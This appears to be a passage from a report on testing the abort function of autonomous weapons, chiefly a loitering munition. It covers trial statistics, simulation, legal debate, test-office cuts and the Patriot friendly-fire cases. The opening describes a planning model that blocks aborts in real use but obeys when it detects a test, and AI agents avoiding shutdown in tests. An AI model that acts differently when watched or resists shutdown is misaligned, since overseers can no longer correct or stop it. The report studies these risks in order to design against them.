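Imperfect recognition of tests would show up in the results as failed aborts. Suppose a planning model blocks half of all aborts in real use, blocks none when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. In 300 trials it would miss about 30 tests, and about 15 aborts would fail. If it recognised 99 tests in 100, testers would expect only one or two failures and would have a 22% chance of seeing none. With perfect recognition, further trials would be useless. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, that strategy limits what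 the results can reveal together. The whole test is then, in effect, one cluster with a correlation of 1.

Testers can remove clues that a test is under way, or add abort commands to ordinary training flights without announcing them. They can also run the same mission with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A weapons tester could try this only if the contract gave access to the model itself.

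Some AI agents have avoided shutdown in tests, which is another reason not to route an abort command through one. If the abort path is separate and the planning model cannot block or delay the abort unit, it matters much less whether the model detects that it is being tested.

### Whether unpredictability rules out certification

Some critics conclude from problems like these that nobody can responsibly certify an unpredictable weapon. The ICRC has made the most influential legal case, but it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC seeks bans on two categories, one of which is unpredictable weapons. The other is weapons that target people directly, according to the ICRC's position paper.

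The ICRC bases its argument on the existing ban on weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of a strike, so the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Commanders cannot make that judgment if they cannot understand, predict or explain what the weapon will do, and the ICRC calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". It is especially worried about learning components that can change after an attack begins, and about swarms, whose performance can be described only with probabilities for anticipated conditions.

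The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that a person has chosen, so its proposed ban could apply to only one of the loitering munition's two modes, the one in which the munition picks its own target.

Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They support this with invented scenarios and general arguments about AI rather than measured failure rates.

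Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that weapons and soldiers have always varied, and that people judge them by how often they fail. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare such weapons to the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is acceptable, because that depends on how many others took it without hallucinating. They accept the use of autonomous weapons only if the risk to civilians is lower than with an all-human force and as low as technology allows. Wood adds that nobody can see inside the mind of a soldier or a combat dog either, yet both can be highly reliable.

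If the munition fails to respond to one abort command in 50 purely by chance, the defenders are right. A commander can plan for a 2% failure rate without knowing which abort will fail, just as artillery officers plan for shells that scatter around the point of aim. Taken literally, the ICRC's objection to relying on probabilities would also apply to artillery.

The jammed final dive is a harder case for Simpson and Müller than the hallucinations caused by mefloquine, because an enemy is deliberately causing the failures. If human pilots in the same war fail to stop 5% of the attacks they should stop, a munition with a 1% failure rate in testing seems to meet Simpson and Müller's first condition easily, but its 15% failure rate in combat will be three times the pilots' rate. Their standard is sensible, but nobody can apply it without knowing the failure rate in that particular war's conditions.

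The comparison with soldiers also has a weak point. One soldier's mistake in bad light doesn't mean the rest of the army will make it that day, but every munition of the same version carries the same recogniser, so they could all make the same mistake in the same conditions. The five failed aborts a buyer expects in a year could therefore all happen in one week over one town.

Even so, the failure to abort during a jammed dive is no longer unpredictable once testers have found it. They know when aborts fail and roughly how often, and a commander can keep the munition away from jammers. Wood argues that testers should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user, instead of seeking one general score. The ICRC similarly says that commanders can assess all possible strikes in advance only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. Both positions are compatible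 with a certificate that covers, for example, one software version used over open country with a clear radio link.

A weapon is hard to justify if it may change during an attack, or if nobody can list the important conditions that affect its behaviour. Defenders can't rely on failure rates from repeated trials, because such a weapon has no stable rate to estimate. The same is true of a weapon that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

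In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks for a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) doubts that predictability is the right focus. Conroy argues that people carefully planned some of the most shocking recent harms to civilians, using AI that did exactly what they asked. This is a good argument against treating predictability as enough to make a weapon acceptable, but it is weaker when applied to an abort function, which is meant to prevent strikes the operator no longer wants.

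Conroy also points out that organisations will disagree about how much predictability is enough, and recent diplomacy has not settled the matter. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a draft text that would require weapons to identify, select and attack targets in an "adequately predictable and reliable" way, and to undergo tests in realistic and varied environments. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia kept states from agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) says the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. Each country's reviewers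 therefore still decide what "adequately" means, and to judge an abort function they will need the failure rate in each condition as well as the average.

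## Planning and running the trials

To find a failure rate for each condition, testers have to choose the conditions before they book the range. Then they decide which combinations to fly, when to command each abort and how to score the results.

### Choosing the conditions

Testers can build the list by following the abort path and asking what might slow or block the command at each step. Distance, hills and jamming affect the radio message, and a crowded scene affects the mission computer. For the loitering munition, a workable list has six conditions: attack phase, link quality, jamming, target type, number of munitions in the air, and processor load. The number of munitions matters because they may share a radio channel and an abort meant for one could reach another.

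Six conditions with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations. With three settings each, there are 729, more than most programmes could fly even once.

Combinatorial coverage needs far fewer runs. Testers choose the runs so that every pair of settings, such as a final dive with a heavy processor load, occurs at least once. The six conditions give 60 such pairs, and these six runs cover them all.

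| Run | Phase | Link | Jamming | Target | Munitions | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | Clear | Off | Lorry | 1 | Light |
| 2 | Dive | Weak | Off | Building | 1 | Heavy |
| 3 | Dive | Clear | On | Lorry | 4 | Light |
| 4 | Dive | Clear | Off | Building | 4 | Heavy |
| 5 | Search | Weak | On | Building | 1 | Light |
| 6 | Search | Weak | On | Lorry | 4 | Heavy |

Six runs are enough to cover every pair of settings because each run covers 15 pairs. But none of the six combines a final dive, a weak link and jamming, which may well be the hardest case. Testers can cover every group of three settings with 12 runs, or add runs for the combinations that worry them.

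Flying each combination once is enough only if the munition responds the same way every time. If half of the aborts fail in one combination, a single run will miss the problem half the time, and five runs will miss it about 3% of the time. If one abort in ten fails, testers need 29 runs of that combination for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Flying all six combinations in the table 29 times each takes 174 runs.

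A designed experiment measures how much each condition changes a result, such as the time from command to pull-up. Testers could fly 16 of the 64 combinations, chosen so that each setting appears in eight runs and the settings of the other conditions are balanced across those runs. The effect of load is the average delay in the eight heavy-load runs minus the average in the eight light-load runs. The same 16 runs also give the effects of the other five conditions. If the delay has a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds between similar runs, each effect has a standard error of 20 milliseconds, so the 400 milliseconds that a crowded street adds in the integrated design would be obvious. Testers who changed one condition at a time would need 56 runs for the same precision.

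| Method | Runs | What testers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 64 | The effect of every condition and combination |
| Designed experiment, half | 32 | The effect of each condition and of each pair |
| Designed experiment, quarter | 16 | The effect of each condition, but some pair effects are mixed together |
| Cover every group of three | 12 | Whether any three settings together cause an obvious failure |
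| Cover every pair | 6 | Whether any two settings together cause an obvious failure |

Testers should randomise the order of the runs. If they fly all the light-load runs in the cool morning and all the heavy-load runs in the hot afternoon, they cannot separate the effect of load from that of heat. Some conditions are hard to switch between dives. If the range can only jam for whole flights, the analysis has to allow for the fact that trials in the same flight may succeed or fail together.

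Testers need a separate set of trials, drawn at random from the buyer's operational profile, to measure the munition's overall failure rate. The sets of runs above can't give that rate because they don't match the proportions in the profile. For example, half of the six runs in the first table take place under jamming, while the profile puts jamming at 10% of aborted attacks.

### Choosing the moment of the command

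The random draw should include the moment of the abort command, because a fixed moment could hide a fault. Suppose the mission computer saves video every two seconds and ignores commands for a tenth of a second while it does so. A command sent at a random moment has a 5% chance of arriving during that tenth of a second. A command that testers always send four seconds into the dive might arrive then in every run or in none.

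A range computer can randomly choose in advance how long before impact to trigger the operator's control, then trigger it when tracking equipment shows that the munition has reached that point. This keeps human reaction time, which needs its own trials, out of the result.

Late commands are the most likely to fail, so testers should add trials in which the command is sent near the last useful moment. For example, they might draw 300 trials from the profile and add 100 with late commands.

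| Time before impact | Share in use | Trials from the profile | Extra trials | Failed aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 seconds | 40% | 120 | 100 | 4 |
| 2–5 seconds | 35% | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| More than 5 seconds | 25% | 75 | 0 | 0 |

Four failures in 400 trials look like a rate of 1%, but late commands make up 55% of the trials and only 40% of real use. Testers correct this by weighting each row by its share in use:

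0.40 × 4/220 + 0.35 × 0/105 + 0.25 × 0/75 ≈ 0.73%

The extra trials have to come on top of the 300. If testers flew only 300 trials and moved some of them, so that 200 were late, 60 in the middle and 40 early, a test with no failures would give an upper confidence bound of about 1.8% instead of 1.0%. With only 40 early trials, they could easily miss a fault that affects only early commands.

Sending a few abort commands after the one-second limit is also useful. With the separate abort path, a command should still work until about 0.7 seconds before impact. Trials between 0.5 and 1 second before impact would show whether that margin exists. These trials fall outside the requirement, so their results belong in a separate part of the test report.

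A failed abort does not have to destroy the test munition. The builder can add a circuit that pulls the munition up at a set height, which testers can treat as the ground. At that height the target looks smaller to the camera than it would at the end of a real attack, so some dives should still go lower.

### Rules to write down before the first flight

Testers should write a dated plan that sets out the scoring rules, the number of trials, the allowed failures and what makes a trial void, such as a jammer that did not switch on.

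Testers also need to commit to one stopping rule. Suppose they start with the 299-trial test and, each time the munition fails, move on to the next longer test, allowing one, two and then three failures. A munition with 99% reliability has at most a 5% chance of passing each test on its own, but about an 11% chance of passing at least one of the four.

Range staff must be free to halt flights for safety at any time. A safety halt does not bias the result if, under the plan, flights later resume from the same count or the test ends without a pass.

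### When testers lose control during a trial

An autonomous vehicle can hurt people on a range before anyone has tested its override. Reuters reported in August 2025 on two accidents in US Navy tests of autonomous boats. During a test off California in July, one boat stalled. While officials worked on a software fault, a second boat hit the side of the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another autonomous boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

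The evidence that the accidents happened is good, since Reuters obtained video of the collision and spoke to four people who knew about the towing accident. The evidence about the causes is weaker because it comes from one unnamed person, who blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and the boats' builders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, which said it stood behind the safety of its product.

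Reuters does not report whether anyone commanded the boats to stop, so the accidents are little evidence of how well their overrides work. Testers can still use them to improve a trial plan. The list of conditions should include towing, loading and recovery, when people are close by and nobody expects the vehicle to move. If one vehicle stalls, testers should stop all others nearby before they work on the fault. If a stop command passes between two companies' products, both sides should log it.

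CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommended adapting test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because uncrewed vehicles pose a different risk to human life. This could make testing more efficient, and it makes sense for a munition alone over an empty range. But people working around an uncrewed vehicle can still be at risk, as they were in the towing accident.

### What simulation adds

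A simulation can produce far more runs than a range. If each simulated dive takes 30 seconds, 100 computers can run 100,000 dives in a little over eight hours. The dives can also take place over a simulated crowded town, whereas no range would allow tests over a real one.

Running a simulation faster than real time can make it less realistic. The Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that some decision software works properly only in real time. This matters for aborts because a few tenths of a second can decide the outcome, and a fast office computer might process a crowded street in a fifth of the time that the munition's computer needs. Testers can avoid the problem by connecting the munition's real computer to simulated cameras and radios, but then they can run only as many dives at once as they have munition computers. The department also advises using the system's actual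 software in the simulation, and notes that programmes may have to negotiate access to that software in the contract.

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose. On a range, testers might freeze the mission computer in ten dives. In simulation, they can run a five-second dive 500 times, freezing the computer a hundredth of a second later each time, then repeat this for a dozen other faults. These runs could show that a freeze blocks the abort only if it happens while the computer is passing control of the fins to the abort unit.

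Adaptive stress testing automates the search for failures. A search program controls the simulated disturbances, such as gusts, lost radio messages and people walking into view. Each dive gets a score:

score = Σ ln p(disturbance at each step) + a bonus if the abort fails, or − a penalty for the margin by which it succeeded

The program repeats the dive many times and learns which disturbances raise the score. The penalty guides it towards near misses, and from there to failures. The first term favours disturbances that are likely in real use, so the program does not report only unlikely failures, such as a hurricane preventing the abort. Suppose the munition's radio loses 1% of messages independently, and each abort command is sent three times. All three copies are then lost once in a million commands. That failure scores higher than one caused by a gust that occurs once in ten million dives,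 so engineers can fix the more likely problem first.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

If the search program runs 10,000 dives and the abort fails in 400, the munition does not have a failure rate of 4%, because the program was steering towards failures. To estimate a rate from runs that make failures more common, testers can use importance sampling. They choose the disturbances from a known distribution that favours trouble, then give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

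estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (over failed runs) f/g

N is the number of runs. For each run, f is the probability of its disturbances in real use, and g is their probability in the simulation.

In the radio example, testers could raise the chance of losing a message from 1% to 50%. All three copies then get lost in one run in eight, or about 1,250 of 10,000 runs. Each of these failures has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008, so the estimate is

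1,250 × 0.000008 / 10,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct rate of one in a million, with a standard error below 3% of that value. A simulation that lost messages at the normal rate would need about 1.4 billion runs to be as precise.

The estimate's precision is misleading if the assumptions about the radio are wrong. The munition receives all three copies of the abort command within 120 milliseconds, so a single burst of interference could block them all. If all losses came in such bursts, one abort command in 100 would fail, which is 10,000 times the estimated rate. The method also underestimates the failure rate, without any warning, if the simulation rarely or never produces the disturbances that matter.

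### Checking the simulation against live flights

A million simulated aborts without a failure give an upper bound of about three failures per million for the simulated munition. Testers have to compare the simulation with live flights before they can apply any such figure to the real munition.

Measurements such as the delay between command and pull-up are much more informative than counts of failures, because failures are so rare. The Department of Defense recommends comparing the spread of the results as well as their averages.

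Suppose the integrated design has 560 milliseconds to respond, and its delay over a fairly busy street averages 400 milliseconds in both simulation and flight. The standard deviation is 40 milliseconds in simulation and 80 in flight. If the delays follow a bell curve, the abort comes too late about once in 32,000 attempts in simulation and once in 44 in flight. In 30 live dives, testers would have an even chance of seeing no late aborts, but the measured delays would clearly show that the simulated spread was too small.

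Before the flights, testers should record the simulation's predictions and decide how large a difference from the flight results they will accept. If engineers use some flights to adjust the simulation, they need other flights to check it. They also have to check it in the difficult conditions, since a good match over desert provides little evidence about a town.

When live results disagree with the simulation, the Department of Defense advises repairing the simulation and repeating the affected simulated tests. Until then, testers should withdraw any failure rate that depends on the faulty part. Simulated runs without failures also stop being useful evidence in the affected conditions. Simulated failures are still worth trying to reproduce in flight, because one live demonstration is enough to confirm them. If testers cannot repair the simulation, they have to rely on live trials, which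 give much weaker bounds on the failure rate, as happened with the Army's air-defence launcher.

### Random seeds and replay

If the munition's software makes random choices, testers should log the seed for every trial, along with the software version, the camera and sensor data, and the arrival time of every message. They can then replay a failed abort on the ground, pause the replay at any step, and change one thing, such as the number of people in view, to check whether the abort still fails.

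A replay may not match the flight if the weapon's behaviour depended on the processor's timing or the order of its calculations. In that case, testers also need a log of the timing and order.

A replay does not count as another trial, because the same seed and the same inputs should give the same result. If testers make 299 simulated runs from ten seeds, with everything else identical, they have only ten different results. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 26%, rather than 1%.

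The trials should use new seeds, chosen in the same way as in the fielded munition. A builder who could pick the seed might try several and submit the one that passes. After engineers repair a fault, they should replay the run that failed and also try many new seeds, in case the repair works only for the original seed.

### What US guidance asks for and leaves open

US guidance supports most of these methods. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense says its regulations require scientific test and analysis techniques, including designed experiments and statistical analysis. It describes simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. It asks testers to build a matrix of test conditions and allow for practical limits on randomisation, but its advice on test design leaves the number of trials to each programme.

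The guidebook describes a cycle in which testers run large batches of cheap tests and use the results to choose a few expensive, realistic ones. The department advises them to concentrate on "maximum value" conditions and avoid tests that the system will obviously pass or fail. This is a good way to find the limits of the munition's abort function, but if testers leave out the obvious cases, they cannot estimate the overall failure rate without reweighting the results or adding trials from the operational profile.

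The department also accepts weaker evidence about an autonomous system if a validated runtime monitor can intervene. For the munition, this would mean having to prove much less about the autonomous system and more about the separate abort unit, which is easier to analyse. It would not reduce the evidence needed for the radio link or anything else that comes before the abort unit.

In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It wants testers involved from the start of development and recommends using formal methods alongside physical tests. It leaves fuller treatment of reinforcement learning and generative AI to later editions. The guidebook also covers the test strategy frameworks of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which have four focus areas. Such a general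 framework can help planners notice a missing type of test, but the number of aborts to fly depends on the weapon's requirement.

In 2025, CNAS recommended that the department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme does not have to build its own. It also asked for guidance that turns the department's AI principles into measurements, and for contracts that require builders to disclose which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise be unaware of "hidden AI". Testers need this information for an abort test because a learned component they don't know about could be in the abort path.

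The guidance may soon change, as DOT&E said in its March 2026 annual report that it would work with others to overhaul testing policy, guidance and manuals. It still supports designed experiments and wants simulations checked continuously against physical tests.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E will have fewer people to review trial plans. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. It had employed 82 civilians and 12 military personnel, a defence official told DefenseScoop. Authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to the GAO. The group for land and expeditionary warfare, which would probably oversee an army's loitering munition, fell from 19 positions to four, then rose to five.

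The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 weapons programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the fast-track middle tier of acquisition. The office's staff told the GAO that the military departments could use this route to avoid some testing requirements, and that staff had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

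Hegseth attributed the cuts to an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said that the office's plans to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, a missile defence programme, had also helped to trigger the decision.

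In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials said the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Warren and Norcross told Hegseth in August that the department had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts. They pointed out that the defence act for 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. They put the original number of civilian positions at 126 and cited the same GAO review, but the table in that review adds up to 89. Acting director Carroll Quade wrote in the March report that the office had kept its objectivity and independence.

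The 2027 budget request would shrink the office further. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists these amounts in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | Enacted for 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live fire test and evaluation | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Operational test activities and analyses | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 336.1 | 112.4 |

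Congress makes the final decision, and it had not passed the 2027 defence appropriations act when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the request.

The department does plan to spend more on test science and technology, asking for $3.8 billion in 2027, up from $1.7 billion in 2026. Some of that money could pay for better simulators and instruments, which would allow more trials of functions such as an abort. But equipment cannot replace an independent reviewer who notices that a trial plan includes no final dives under jamming, and a loitering munition that takes the fast-track route may not have such a reviewer. The buyer could hire an outside statistician to approve the plan, but the statistician would lack the director's legal power to decide how many munitions the department buys for the test.

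## Testing whether operators can use the override in time

In the trials described so far, a range computer activates the abort control at a chosen moment. In combat, a person first has to notice that something is wrong, which takes some of the few seconds available. The buyer therefore needs a separate requirement and separate trials for the operator.

### The operator's five seconds

To override an attack, an operator has to notice something unexpected, understand it, decide to stop the attack, and press the control. The control station then transmits the command. The munition's own trials already cover transmission as part of the abort path, but the other four steps depend on the operator.

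Suppose the munition dives at a bus that its image recogniser has labelled as a lorry, and the operator can first see the mistake six seconds before impact. The munition needs the last second to carry out the abort, so the operator has five seconds to respond. Noticing might take 1 second, recognising the bus 0.7, deciding 0.5 and pressing the control 0.3. That adds up to 2.5 seconds, which seems to leave plenty of time.

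But some responses take much longer than others. Response times typically have a long tail of slow ones, and a common way to describe them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the median is 2.5 seconds and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of commands that come too late is

P(T > 5) = 1 − Φ((ln 5 − ln 2.5) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.39) ≈ 8%

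where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the mistake becomes visible only four seconds before impact, the operator has three seconds and about 36% of commands come too late. Delays in the video matter too. If the picture reaches the screen half a second late, the 8% becomes 12%.

With six seconds' warning and a munition that carries out 99% of timely commands, the chance of stopping the attack is 0.92 × 0.99, or about 91%. With four seconds' warning, it is about 64%. A certificate that covers only the mechanism would show 99% in both cases.

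Such a certificate also encourages the builder to improve the munition's reliability when a longer warning would help more. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9%, which takes about ten times as many trials to show, adds less than one percentage point to the overall figure. One more second of warning would raise that figure from 91% to 95%. A sharper camera or a slower dive might therefore save more people than a better abort unit.

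The calculation assumes that every operator eventually notices the bus. If one in ten never does, the overall figure falls to 82%. Testers should count these cases as failures, because an average response time leaves out operators who never responded.

### Why variable behaviour hides errors

The more a weapon's normal behaviour varies, the larger a fault has to become before its operator can notice it.

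Suppose the munition normally strays from its expected path with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and operators become suspicious at three times that, or 6 metres. If a fault pushes it towards a neighbouring house at 6 metres per second, they notice after one second. If the standard deviation is 5 metres, they notice the same fault only at 15 metres, after 2.5 seconds. The operator loses 1.5 of the five seconds, and the share of late commands rises from 8% to about 25%.

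Operators could react anyway when the second munition is 6 metres off its expected path, but it is that far off about 23% of the time when nothing is wrong. They would call off many good attacks or learn to ignore the signs.

The builder can help by showing the operator a marker on the munition's predicted point of impact, which would reveal a change of target before the flight path did. Testers should check that the marker is based on what the munition is steering towards, since a marker based on the original order would stay on the lorry while the munition flew at the house.

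### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of how the shootdowns happened.

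The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. The Patriot's identification system sent a radio query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

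The Patriot crew had little information that could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, which all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters over a neighbouring battery's radio and had a poorer picture of the air traffic. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.

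The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they had less than a minute and that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the symbol appeared and when the crew had to commit. The inquiry's figure seems safer for the whole episode because its board had witness statements from both countries and data from the Tornado's recorder.

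Even a minute is 12 times as long as the five seconds the munition's operator has. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence.

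Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This arrangement failed near Karbala on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot.

There are two accounts of what happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports reinforced each other, and the operators grew "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same missile. The command centre then ordered two launches.

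In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

The accounts disagree about the order to fire, and it is unclear from the public evidence which is right. In Central Command's version, people took several reports as confirmation, but all of them were wrong. For the loitering munition, a second operator who sees the same "lorry" label on the same video would be a similarly weak check.

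An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not terminating the engagement after the launch, arguing that there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls the board's argument hindsight bias, and Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Either way, the crew had an abort function and did not use it in time. A test of whether Patriot missiles obey an abort command would not have revealed this problem.

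### What the Patriot tests had missed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units in the war engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. The board judged that operating Patriot largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for conditions with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

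The Army had evidence of the problem before the war. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and the crews' training did not include the information. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the system's mistakes but never tested that assumption.

Part of the reason was that Army testers classed soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue, like maintenance, rather than as part of the system's performance. They relied heavily on questionnaires, which are a poor way to find out what operators have failed to notice. Crews had also practised what an Army board called "rote drills", so they had little experience of deciding when the computer was wrong.

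These problems continued after the war. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix them, Hawley's team still saw frequent mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them. Years later, DOT&E found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had mistaken for an anti-ship missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship's second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation as finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the team could not help restore it. Sailors on watch did not know that the identification system had failed, and others ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. If the person who sees the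 error has to tell someone else to press the control, operator trials should include that conversation and the noise around it.

### Why people miss rare errors

Most attacks that an operator watches will need no abort, which makes the exceptions harder to spot. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated luggage for target objects. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

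Experience does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed specialists the same breast scans in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the specialists missed 30% of the cancers when cancers were as rare as in normal clinical work, and 12% when cancers were common. The effect can be much stronger when a particular kind of target is very rare. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

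Boredom may explain much of this. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups. Soldiers watching a live attack have more reason to concentrate than volunteers looking for letters on their home computers, so the effect may not be the same size for them. But an operator may watch an empty road for an hour before the dive, and a test that starts with the dive doesn't include that hour.

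These findings are a problem for testers, who want to plant many errors to get enough data. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows how planting many errors can make operators look better than they are. In the study, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. Another block added 50 displays with feedback, and for about half the students all 50 contained a target, which raised the overall share of targets to 25%. These students then found more of the targets in the original 250 displays, even though targets there were no more common than before.

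The improvement was greatest for the kind of target the extra displays contained. If testers keep planting buses, operators may become very good at spotting buses but still miss an ambulance.

The same effect could be useful after fielding. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into scans of real luggage to train and monitor screeners. An army could add simulated errors to its operators' practice sessions. It should not insert them into live video, because an operator could call off a real attack because of a simulated pedestrian, or dismiss a real pedestrian as a test.

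### Designing the operator trials

If one attack in 100 contains an error, testers would need about 10,000 attacks to see how operators handle 100 errors. That many attacks would be impractical with real munitions, but testers could approximate them in a simulator that uses the real control station. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing calls for simulating "infrequent and dangerous conditions" and for measuring operators' mental and physical state, which could show when their attention is dropping.

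One workable plan uses 100 operators, each supervising 20 simulated attacks over a four-hour shift. Testers plant one error at a random point in each of these shifts and do not tell the operators that the trial is about aborts. Some extra operators get a shift with no error, so that operators who hear about the trial from a colleague cannot be sure they will see one. Testing 100 operators once each is better than testing ten operators ten times each, because one person's results are correlated and an operator who has just seen an error will be looking for the next.

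One error in 20 attacks is five times the assumed combat rate of one in 100, so the results will probably be too favourable. Testers can get an idea of how much by giving another group four errors in 20 attacks and comparing the share each group misses. If the second group misses a much smaller share, the miss rate in combat is probably higher than in either group.

If eight of the 100 operators respond too late or not at all, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 14%. The testers can then report with 95% confidence that operators with this training stop at least 86% of such attacks in time under the conditions of the trial. They should report this figure instead of the observed success rate of 92%.

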